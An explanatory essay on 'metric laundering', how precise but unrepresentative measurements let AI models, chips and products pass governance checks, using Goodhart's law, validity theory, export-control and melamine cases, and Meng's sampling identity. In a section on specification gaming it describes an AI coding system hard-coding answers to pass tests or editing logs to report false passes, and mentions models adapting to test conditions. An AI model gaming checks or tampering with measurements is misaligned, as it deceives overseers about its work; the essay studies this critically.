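# Measurement Validity and Metric Laundering: Passing a Governance Check with Precise but Unrepresentative Numbers

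## What a governance check measures, and what makes a measurement valid

A governance check is a rule that turns a measured number into a verdict such as pass, fail or "needs review". Regulators test cars for emissions, hold banks to capital ratios and measure how long hospital patients wait. AI models now face such checks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as indicators of a model's systemic risk. Developers whose models are classified as posing systemic risk take on many more duties.

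Metric laundering means passing a check by choosing measurements that are accurate, and often very precise, but unrepresentative of what the check is meant to assess. These measurements can mislead an overseer because they describe the wrong cases, or the right cases under unusually favorable conditions.

### From goal to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a regulator worries that people will come to harm by following an AI assistant's medical advice, and rules that at most 2.5% of the assistant's replies to health questions may be dangerous. The assistant answers a million health questions a month. Of these, 900,000 are routine, such as how long a cold lasts, and the assistant answers 1% of them dangerously. The other 100,000 are hard, such as questions about chest pain, mixtures of drugs, or a child who has swallowed something, and it answers 21% of them dangerously. That makes 9,000 plus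 21,000 dangerous replies in a million, or 3.0%, so the assistant should fail. In real life nobody would know these figures, so the regulator needs a measurement.

The regulator wants to control the harm people actually suffer, which is the goal quantity, H. The text of the rule instead concerns the share of replies that are dangerous. The true value of that share, over everything the rule covers, is the named quantity, Q, which here is 3.0%. H and Q can already differ, since a dangerous reply that everyone ignores hurts no one, while a single bad reply about an overdose may kill. It is also hard to justify choosing one Q over another. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on AI impact assessments, considers the usual answer, which is to have a large and mixed group of experts translate values into metrics, but the experts then need a basis for their own choice.

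Nobody can grade a million replies, so someone picks the cases to test. Someone also chooses which version of the assistant answers, on what date, and whether it gets one clear question or a long, anxious conversation. Doctors grade the replies, and a formula turns the grades into a percentage. Someone must decide whether a refusal counts as a safe reply or is left out of the total. If the developer has run the test several times, someone decides which result to report. The overseer compares the reported number, called the reading (M), with the 2.5% threshold and announces a verdict.

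So the chain has eight links: goal quantity, named quantity, sampled cases, test conditions, formula, reported result, threshold, and verdict. A mistake at any one of them can make the verdict invalid, even if the others are sound. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that someone can measure a property perfectly and still reach an invalid conclusion if the threshold doesn't fit the context or the actual consequences of getting a case wrong.

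Someone with a stake in the verdict may control any of these links. The developer may lobby over the wording of the rule, supply the questions, run the test on its own machines and pay the auditor. This is close to normal for AI, according to Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026). *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that measurement happens inside the same ecosystem that produces the models, under the same competitive pressures, and so can't provide an outside view of them.

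### Precise, accurate, representative, reliable

People use these four words loosely, and much metric laundering depends on that. Two ways of testing the invented assistant show how the four words differ in meaning.

An auditor draws 400 questions at random from the full million. On average she will find 12 dangerous replies, or 3.0%, but the share will vary by chance from sample to sample. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share of dangerous replies and n is the number of questions drawn. Here it is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.85 percentage points, so roughly 95% of such tests would give a result between 1.3% and 4.7%.

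The developer tests 40,000 questions, all routine. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 40,000), or about 0.05 percentage points. Almost every repeat of this test would give a result between 0.9% and 1.1%.

Precision is how little a reading would vary if someone took it again in the same way, and the developer's test is about 17 times more precise than the auditor's. Accuracy is how close a reading is to the true value. Against a Q of 3.0%, the developer's reading is off by 2 points every time, while the auditor's is typically off by 0.85. The auditor's test is more accurate because its sample is more representative, meaning that the measured cases better reflect all the cases the claim is about. The auditor drew at random from the whole million, so the sample represents all of them, apart from chance variation. The developer's cases represent only the routine questions, so adding another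 40,000 routine questions would make the reading more precise but no closer to 3.0%.

A measurement is reliable if measuring the same thing again later gives the same score. Suppose the doctors regrade the auditor's 400 replies a month later and mark 20 as dangerous instead of 12. The measured rate rises from 3.0% to 5.0% although no reply has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought these ideas from the social sciences to computer scientists, gives a real example. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

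The auditor's small random test will wrongly pass the assistant about one time in three, because 10 or fewer dangerous replies out of 400 can easily occur by chance. That makes it a bad test, but the developer's test will wrongly pass the assistant every time. The developer's test will also look much better, because it uses a hundred times as many cases and its results barely vary between repeats.

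Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to the absence of bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, similarly treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Taking more measurements reduces the random error in their average. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, if a person's height is measured often enough with an unbiased ruler, the average will settle on the true height. With a biased ruler, the average will still settle, but on the wrong height.

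The developer's 1.0% is an accurate figure for the share of replies to routine questions that are dangerous, and it becomes inaccurate only when someone offers it as an answer to the regulator's question.

### Four ways a reading can fail to support a conclusion

Validity is how far the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a measurement, so it is a property of the conclusion more than of the test. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

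Their example is an AI system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is decent evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Textbook accuracy is a criterion, which one can measure directly, while reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that one can measure only through indicators. Safety and fairness are also constructs, and most of the claims that governance checks exist to settle are about properties like these.

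A test has **content validity** if its cases cover everything the claim is about, in sensible proportions, and nothing else. Comparing the test questions with a log of what users ask can show whether it is missing. If a tenth of users' questions are hard and none of the test questions are, the test lacks content validity. Jacobs and Wallach find a similar problem in COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest.

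**Criterion validity** is agreement with an outcome or standard that people already have reason to trust. The measurement may predict a later outcome or match one measured at the same time. In the invented example, if assistants with low danger scores put as many users in hospital as those with high scores, the score has no criterion validity for harm. A similar problem arose with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by expected cost, on the assumption that the costliest patients were the neediest. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach retell, found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not comparably healthy, because Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

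**Construct validity** concerns whether a number tracks the abstract property or only something correlated with it. Two signs of trouble are that the number disagrees with other sound measures of the same property, or that it varies with something it should be unrelated to. Suppose the doctors grading the assistant tend to approve any reply that ends by telling the user to see a physician. The safety score would then partly measure how replies end. An easy test is to add that sentence to some dangerous replies and see whether their grades improve. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores that rely on arrests, and all of them would share the same flaw.

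**External validity** is whether a result holds outside the test, such as with other users, in another language, or six months later. Someone can show that a result lacks it by measuring again in the new setting and getting a different number, but mostly people don't measure again. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release has become quite sophisticated while monitoring after release remains underdeveloped. For many AI systems, then, there is little evidence about whether results hold outside the test.

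Researchers disagree on how to classify these kinds of validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat coverage, prediction and the rest as seven aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the types separate, partly because a test can be useful for predicting something even when nobody can say what it measures. They also add another type, consequential validity, which covers the effects of using a test. Under either scheme, validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that it isn't a yes-or-no property. A governance check still has to end in a yes or a no, so the overseer must decide how much validity is enough, and few rules give any guidance on that.

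### What pressure does to a measure

The discussion so far has treated measures as fixed. In the 1970s, two social scientists described what happens to a measure once consequences depend on it.

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. To control inflation, central banks had begun to guide policy by the money supply, each using the definition of money that had shown the steadiest link with national income. By 1975 many of those links had broken, and the worst breaks were in the definitions the banks had chosen. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which divides the law into four forms, quotes Goodhart as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A first-person account, reposted by a central banking blog in 2018 as *Goodhart's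 law*, describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Marilyn Strathern later reworded it into the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

An overseer can also have a stake in a check being passed. According to the same account, authorities that have set a target like to show that they've met it, and may be lenient about manipulation they have noticed.

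In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should be monitoring. Campbell's claim goes beyond Goodhart's law, which is about a number losing its meaning, to include damage to the process the number is meant to track.

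One of his illustrations comes from Texarkana, where a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test, which they had done. Most people thought it a scandal, although the scores were real.

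### Metric laundering and its neighbours

Texarkana is a fair example of what "metric laundering" is supposed to mean. The term suggests money laundering, where the banknotes are genuine but someone has hidden their history. It has no settled literature or standard definition.

The idea has a close formal counterpart in *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), a mathematical model of two AI agents competing for users. One agent audits its own actions by scoring harm on four axes and adding the scores with weights λ. The community cares about the same axes but has its own weights, δ. If ΔH lists the harm averted on each axis relative to the rival agent, the audit guarantees that λ·ΔH is never negative, but it doesn't guarantee this for the community's welfare, δ·ΔH. In a made-up example with two axes, the agent averts 2 units of harm on one axis and adds 3 units on the other. An audit with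 weights of 1 and 0.1 scores this as 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, an improvement, but a community with weights of 0.5 and 1 gets 1 − 3 = −2 and is worse off. The audit has calculated its score correctly and still certified a reduction in harm to people the agent has harmed. In the model, this can happen without bad faith, simply because the audit's weights differ from the community's.

Laundering differs from both falsification and honest error. If the developer of the invented assistant measures 3.0% and reports 1.0%, that is falsification, and an overseer with access to the records can show that the number is false. If the developer's engineers test routine questions because those were the only ones on file, and nobody realizes that users ask harder ones, that is an honest error. In laundering, the number is true, as in the honest error, but someone chose it because it would pass.

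Several established terms overlap with metric laundering. Window dressing, a term from finance, means making accounts look better around the date when outsiders will examine them. Fairwashing is making an unfair system look fair, for instance by giving a flattering explanation of its decisions. Safetywashing is presenting work as progress on safety when it is mainly something else, such as progress on general capability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, uses "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It also mentions New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet every requirement and still assess bias incompletely. These terms mostly describe the impression someone creates, while metric laundering is a way of creating it through the choice of what to measure, and the term applies only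 where there is a check to pass.

### Intent, and doing without it

The definition depends on choice, so investigators need to establish whether the audited party acted deliberately. Confessions are rare, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as internal messages and records of tests that someone ran but never reported. A departure from the party's usual practice can also suggest intent, for example when a developer tests on hard questions for its engineers and easy ones for the regulator. Sometimes the mechanism itself is evidence. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test, and it is hard to think of an innocent purpose for that.

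The direction of a developer's choices can also suggest intent. Suppose a developer made five free decisions about a test and all five lowered the reading. If the decisions were independent and each was equally likely to raise or lower the reading, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. This isn't proof, and the assumption of independence is weak because convenience alone can push every decision the same way. Easy questions, for example, take less effort to collect and less time to grade.

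Intent bears on whether to punish someone, but it may not matter much when deciding whether to trust a number. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a study of heights on dating websites, in which men overstated their height more often than women and by more. The researchers suspected deliberate deception. But the errors are the same size whether or not they were deliberate, and anyone who treats them as random noise will get wrong answers.

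AI systems may also produce misleading test results without anyone intending it. Gasser and colleagues argue that models can adapt to test conditions without a developer directing them to, though their essay offers no experiment to support this. Accidents in training are easier to document. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had been included in the training data by mistake. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect ability or prior exposure to the questions, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

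## Measurement problems and specification problems

When a reading misstates the quantity the rule names, the check has a measurement problem. When the rule names a quantity that misses the goal, the check has a specification problem, and it would still have one if every reading were perfect. In symbols:

H − M = (H − Q) + (Q − M)

The left side is the difference between the harm people suffer and the number the overseer sees. On the right, H − Q is the specification gap and Q − M is the measurement gap. The equation is trivially true, because Q cancels out, but it separates two faults that look the same from outside, since in both cases the overseer sees a good number while people come to harm. If harm means hospital admissions and the rule counts replies, nobody can subtract one from the other, and the equation is only a guide to where to look for the fault.

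### Replacing the reading with the true value

Another invented medical assistant gives dangerous advice in 6 of every 100 exchanges with users, so H is 6%. The rule, though, limits the share of individual replies that are dangerous. Each exchange has two replies, so 100 exchanges contain 200 replies. Four exchanges contain one dangerous reply each and two contain two, which makes 8 dangerous replies and a Q of 4%. The developer reports an M of 2.05% because its sample has too few hard questions. This reading understates the harm by 3.95 percentage points, of which 2 come from the specification gap and 1.95 from the measurement gap.

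Replacing the reading with the true value of Q and checking the verdict again shows which gap caused a bad pass. If the ceiling is 2.5%, the reported 2.05% passes but the true 4% fails, so the check has a measurement problem. With a ceiling of 5%, both figures pass, yet 6 exchanges in 100 still contain dangerous advice, so the check has a specification problem. The reading is still wrong in the second case, but correcting it would not change the verdict.

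That second result depends on how much harm is considered acceptable. If the regulator would accept dangerous advice in 8% of exchanges, a pass at 6% is correct and nothing needs fixing.

A check can have both problems. With an honest reading, the developer would have to improve the assistant to meet the 2.5% ceiling. The developer could pass by cutting the dangerous replies from 8 to 5, starting with the exchanges that contain two. Q would then be exactly 2.5%, but the 5 remaining dangerous replies would be in 5 different exchanges, so H would fall only from 6% to 5%.

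The two gaps can also cancel, in which case fixing only the measurement makes the check worse. If unusually strict doctors graded the original assistant and reported 6% instead of the true 4%, it would fail under the 5% ceiling, as it should. Correcting the grading would then let it pass.

### Chips that fit under the limit

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, began requiring a license to sell advanced computing chips to China. It wanted to slow China's military modernization, including the training of AI models with military uses. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded the limits on both how many operations it performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, known as its interconnect speed.

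Nvidia, the American chip designer, then made the A800 and the H800, versions for the Chinese market with a slower interconnect. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as legal. The chips were below the limit, so correcting any error in their reported figures would not have changed the result. Yet a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that some chips the limits did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That is a specification problem, and the bureau treated it as one by rewriting the rule. When a commenter on the earlier rule suggested that companies' compliance programs should reduce the need for more controls, the bureau replied that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

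The new rule stopped using interconnect speed as a criterion. It kept the old performance limit of 4,800, on a scale the bureau calls total processing performance, and added a limit on performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800. The density limit was also meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, since three chips scoring 1,600 each add up to 4,800. CSET explains that lowering the performance limit to 1,600 instead would have caught gaming chips and discontinued products that the government did not want to control. Under the new rule, a data-center chip scoring 2,000 needs a license if its area is 300 square millimeters (a density of 6.7, above the limit of 5.92) but not if its area is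 800 (a density of 2.5).

Nvidia adapted again with a chip called the H20. heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) mentions reports that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s for DeepSeek, a family of Chinese AI models. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the US government told the company in April 2025 that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory), its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. This restored interconnect speed as a criterion 18 months after the bureau had removed it, and added memory bandwidth. In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) put the cost of unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion.

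All these revisions applied only to shipments of chips. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in another country, a gap that CSET had pointed out in 2023. In November 2026 the bureau published a rule on this. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That equals 2,500 chips at the old threshold of 4,800 units per chip.

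The evidence for a specification problem is the bureau's own finding about training capability. Sales just under the limit aren't enough to show that it was badly drawn. The bureau had wanted to restrict particular technologies without hurting trade more than necessary, so some chips had to be permitted. The finding doesn't establish how much the A800 helped China's military, and CSET regarded the effect of the whole policy on military AI as an open question.

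The government's aim has also changed. According to Fortune (2025), it signaled in July 2025 that it might allow H20 sales after all as part of a trade truce. In January 2026 it began to consider license applications for the H200, which had previously faced a presumption of denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing of the chips' performance in the United States. Such testing guards well against false readings, but the A800 would have passed it.

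### Melamine in milk

In 2008, Chinese parents fed their babies formula that contained melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. Nearly 300,000 children fell ill, many with kidney stones, and six died, according to the Chinese health ministry. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine to hide the dilution.

The trick worked because the standard protein test measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by a fixed factor to estimate protein. The factor for milk is 6.38, because about 16% of milk protein is nitrogen. This works well for ordinary milk, where nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine contains no protein but is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram adds more than four grams to the protein estimate.

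Whether this was a measurement problem depends on which quantity one takes the rule to specify. If the rule requires a minimum amount of protein, Q is the true protein content, and the nitrogen test gave too high a value. The watered milk would have failed on a true reading, so this is a measurement problem, and the remedy is a test that can distinguish protein from other sources of nitrogen. But food standards often specify the method along with the property. If the rule requires a minimum protein content as determined by the nitrogen method, Q is whatever that method gives. In that case the laboratories measured Q correctly, the milk met the standard, and the problem is in the rule.

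There was a specification problem even on the first interpretation. Melamine made the children ill, and a perfect protein test would still have passed milk that contained melamine, as long as it had enough protein. The test would have helped a lot by removing the suppliers' reason for adding melamine, but it wouldn't have measured the danger. Later in 2008, the Chinese authorities set limits on melamine itself.

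### Goodhart's law at both gaps

The decomposition shows where a gap is but not how it arose. The four forms of Goodhart's law distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant are more useful for that. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a score M, and permits anything whose score reaches a cut-off c. This is a governance check, except that high scores are good, so G goes up as harm goes down. Their model doesn't distinguish a reading from a named quantity, so M can stand for either, and each form can produce either gap.

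**Regressional** Goodhart can arise from chance alone. Suppose 100 assistants all have a true rate of dangerous replies of 3.0%, and an auditor tests each of them on 400 random questions against a ceiling of 2.5%. About a third will pass, though they are exactly as dangerous as the ones that fail. This is a measurement gap, because the auditor has selected assistants whose samples happened to contain fewer dangerous replies. The same effect occurs at the specification gap when the named quantity is only loosely related to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Even if their height is measured accurately, the tallest candidates will tend to be less exceptional in ability than in height.

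The same paper calls this form the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for an extreme score. If errors vary as much as real merit does, and both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. Both claims are right, because discounting a score that was raised by luck corrects the estimate without making the person any better.

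In **extremal** Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Among ordinary assistants, fewer dangerous replies probably means less harm. An assistant that refuses every health question gives no dangerous replies, but it also gives no help to someone with chest pain. The true value of Q is zero and the harm remains, so this is a specification gap. Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge is an example of the measurement gap, because it reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

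**Causal** Goodhart happens when someone tries to improve one thing by changing another that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Suppose a regulator notices that assistants that cite medical sources tend to give safer advice, and makes the share of replies with a citation the named quantity, Q. Developers add citations and Q itself rises, but the advice is as dangerous as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same possibility in training language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and further training then produces longer answers that are no better. The same mechanism can create a measurement gap. If doctors give higher grades to replies that end by recommending a physician, a developer who adds that sentence everywhere raises the measured value without changing Q.

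**Adversarial** Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals, who can exploit any of the other three types. Metric laundering is a form of it. Nvidia exploited the specification gap when it redesigned its chips, while Volkswagen used software that recognized an emissions test to exploit the measurement gap.

Manheim and Garrabrant also give a small model of how such a party can profit without altering the regulator's score. The score is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant factor X, so by picking high scores, the regulator tends to pick cases where X is large. The other party benefits from this selection if it has already arranged for its own interests to be best served in those cases. For instance, a developer might submit several versions of an assistant for approval, having made sure that the most profitable one also benefits most from the test's blind spots. The regulator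 will then tend to choose that version.

### When a stricter cut-off stops helping

When a score is imperfect, whether demanding a better one works depends on the errors, especially on how often very large errors occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simplest case, M = G + ξ, where the score M is the goal G plus an unrelated error ξ. If ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal, the correlation between score and goal over all candidates is 1/√(1 + ε²), which is close to 1 when errors are small. They then examine how that correlation changes within the top-scoring fraction α of candidates.

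If the goal and the errors both follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls toward zero, but so slowly that the score stays useful as long as the selected fraction α is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). With an overall correlation of 0.99, one can select the best candidate out of tens of billions before the score loses its value.

The case is different for heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For these, the paper suggests a rule of thumb that one shouldn't select a fraction smaller than about ε. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. With 0.9, it is the top 49%, so one can do little more than discard the worse half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

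The reason is easiest to see when merit has an upper bound and errors don't. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 3, and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Nobody can reach 3 on merit, so everyone who passes has had a large error in their favor. A candidate with G = 1 needs an error of at least 2, and one with G = 0 needs at least 3. Under a power law, an error that is known to exceed some size exceeds it on average by an amount proportional to that size. With β = 3.5, where β sets how quickly large errors become rarer, the formula for the average score of those who pass is

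3 + (3 − G)/(β − 2)

which gives 4.3 for the best candidates and 5 for the worst. Worthless candidates are less likely to pass, but those who do pass score higher on average. So the score and the goal are now negatively correlated, and anyone who raises the cut-off further makes things worse. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the average merit of the selected candidates first rises as the cut-off goes up, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been if someone had picked at random.

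They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the system has shown. They choose among 100,000 versions of the system using a score that underestimates this shift. The score and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which many people would consider good. The version with the highest score, 61,099, has a goal value of 986, while the best version has a goal value of 56,539. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a good correlation across all candidates can be almost no help in predicting the goal value of the one with the highest score.

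Real errors are often related to the goal. The maker of a dangerous product, for example, may have more to hide. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption that the error and the goal are independent. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the result still holds. The correlation goes to zero, but the goal keeps improving as the cut-off rises, which they call the benign case. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low values of the goal, and raising the cut-off pushes the goal down to its minimum. Oddly, it gets there faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the cut-off reduces the expected goal to a quarter for one tail and to an eighth for a lighter one. An overseer therefore needs to know who benefits from the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

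I expect errors to have heavy tails wherever cheating is possible, because a defeat device or leaked test questions can produce an error far larger than ordinary noise.

 How common they are in practice is unknown, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies to find out.

### Effort moves to what earns the reward

So far, the regulator has only chosen among fixed candidates. But people change what they do when a reward depends on it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences for an employer who can measure only some of an employee's tasks.

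Suppose a safety engineer can spend her time either lowering the rate of dangerous replies to single questions, which the regulator measures, or studying failures in long conversations, which nobody measures. Both are equally tiring. She likes her work enough to put in a full week for a fixed salary, and since she doesn't mind how she divides her time, she divides it as her employer would like. If the employer then offers a bonus for each point the measured rate falls, even a small bonus moves all her hours to single replies, because only those hours earn extra. More realistically, she would tire of doing only one thing, so some of her time would move, and a bigger bonus would move more of it.

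Holmström and Milgrom conclude that if the unmeasured task is essential, it may be best to pay no bonus for the measured one. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. They use this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure part of the output.

A governance check's specification gap therefore isn't constant. Raising the penalty for failing may widen the gap between H and Q even when every reading is exact and honestly reported, because it draws effort away from whatever the rule leaves out. This effect depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on single replies also makes long conversations safer, a stronger incentive helps with both.

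In machine learning, these problems are called specification gaming and measurement tampering. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes specification gaming as an AI system following "the letter of its instructions but not the intent". Measurement tampering is when a system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work. Suppose a developer asks a coding system to make a program pass ten tests. If the system writes code that recognizes those ten inputs and returns the expected answers, it is gaming the specification. The program really does pass, so an accurate count would still show ten passes. If the system instead edits the log to show ten passes when there were six, it is tampering with the measurement, and an accurate count would show six.

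### Is the line just a matter of interpretation?

The melamine case suggests an objection to this distinction. Reading one phrase differently moved the fault from the instrument to the rule, although the facts of the case had not changed. People disagree about what safety and fairness mean, so they will also disagree about what a rule about them refers to. The Texarkana contractors took advantage of this when they said that the agreed goal was a higher score on one test.

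The objection is right that the line between measurement problems and specification problems depends on interpretation, but the line still determines the remedy. A measurement problem calls for a better instrument, a fairer sample or a more independent tester. None of these helps with a specification problem, which requires someone to rewrite the rule. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had responded to the A800 by buying better test equipment, it would have obtained a more precise figure for a chip that was still legal to export.

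Whether a problem is one of measurement or specification often decides legal liability too. A company that reports a false value for the named quantity has usually broken the existing rule, while one that meets a badly written rule has usually complied. Punishing the second company would mean enforcing a rule that nobody had written when it acted, which is why the bureau changed its limits for future sales. Other laws may still apply, however. Chinese courts punished people for putting melamine in food without needing to settle what the protein standard named.

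After a scandal, the audited party would rather the failure be classed as a specification problem, since that means it followed the rule, while the overseer would rather call it a measurement problem, which means the rule was sound and someone else got around it. They have less to argue about when a food standard states in advance whether it applies to protein itself or to the result of a nitrogen test.

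## Choosing the sample: how a large data set gives a precise wrong answer

The second invented assistant had a true rate of dangerous replies of 4% and a reported rate of 2.05%. A developer can produce a gap like that even if it grades every reply correctly. Suppose the assistant sends 10 million replies a year, of which 400,000 are dangerous. The developer audits 100,000 of the 10 million and finds 2,050 dangerous ones. The audit then included about 0.51% of the dangerous replies and 1.02% of the others, so a dangerous reply was half as likely to be audited as any other. This could happen by accident, for instance if a privacy filter that removes conversations containing medical details also removes many of those in which the advice goes wrong.

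The usual formula gives this reading a 95% margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. By that calculation, the rate is between 1.96% and 2.14%, well under the 2.5% ceiling, so the assistant passes.

### Where the error comes from

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows in a short derivation that exactly three factors determine how far a sample average falls from the true average.

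Give every reply two numbers. G is 1 if the reply is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. R is 1 if the reply is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The average of G over all N replies is the true rate, 4%. The average of R is the share of replies in the sample, f = n/N, which here is 1%. The average of R × G is the share of all replies that are both dangerous and in the sample, which is 2,050 in 10 million, or 0.0205%. Dividing this by f gives the sample's own rate, 2.05%. The error is that rate minus the true one:

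error = avg(RG)/f − avg(G) = [avg(RG) − f × avg(G)]/f

The term in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how much the two vary together. If dangerous replies had been as likely to be sampled as other replies, 4% of the sampled 1% would be dangerous, or 0.04% of all replies. The actual figure is 0.0205%, so the covariance is −0.0195%, and dividing by 1% gives an error of −1.95 percentage points.

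A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of G, and dividing by f, gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between whether a case is in the sample and the value being measured. The second depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and the third on how much the value varies across cases. In the example, −0.01 × 9.95 × 0.196 = −0.0195, the same 1.95 points as before.

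The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, regardless of how it was drawn. But it assumes that the recorded values are right. If the doctors misgraded some replies, that would be a further error.

The developer's ρ of −0.01 would be negligible in most research, but it is about 32 times the Size typical of a simple random sample. That typical size is about 1/√(N−1), or 0.0003 for a population of 10 million replies. Under random sampling, ρ shrinks as the population grows, just fast enough that the error doesn't depend on the population's size. This is why pollsters can ignore how many people live in a country. In other kinds of sample, nothing makes ρ shrink. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ√(N−1), so it grows with the population if ρ stays the same. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. If the assistant sent a billion replies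 and the developer audited 1% of them with the same ρ, the reading would still be 1.95 points too low, but it would be 316 standard errors from the truth instead of 32.

### What 100,000 replies are worth

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the sample in hand. To find it, set the two squared errors equal. A random sample of m replies has an average squared error of about σ²/m, while the developer's sample has a squared error of ρ² × (1−f)/f × σ². These are equal when

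m ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

With f = 0.01 and ρ = −0.01, m is about 100, so the developer learns about as much about the true rate from grading 100,000 replies as from grading 100 random ones.

Even that overstates the value of the developer's audit. A random sample of 100 replies would have a margin of error of almost 4 points, so readers would know not to rely on the result. It would also wrongly pass the assistant only about 23% of the time, while the developer's sample always does.

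The natural response to doubts about a sample is to collect more data. If dangerous replies remain exactly half as likely as the others to enter the sample, this is what happens:

| Replies audited | Expected reading | Stated margin (points) | Worth in random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.04% | ±0.28 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 2.04% | ±0.09 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.04% | ±0.03 | about 100 |
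| 9,800,000 | 2.04% | ±0.01 | about 100 |

The last row illustrates Meng's warning that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The developer has audited 98% of the assistant's replies, including every harmless one and half of the dangerous ones. The estimate hasn't changed, because the 200,000 missing replies are all dangerous, but the margin of error has narrowed around the wrong number.

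Making the selection slightly fairer helps much more. The effective sample size is proportional to 1/ρ², so cutting ρ by a fifth raises it by more than half.

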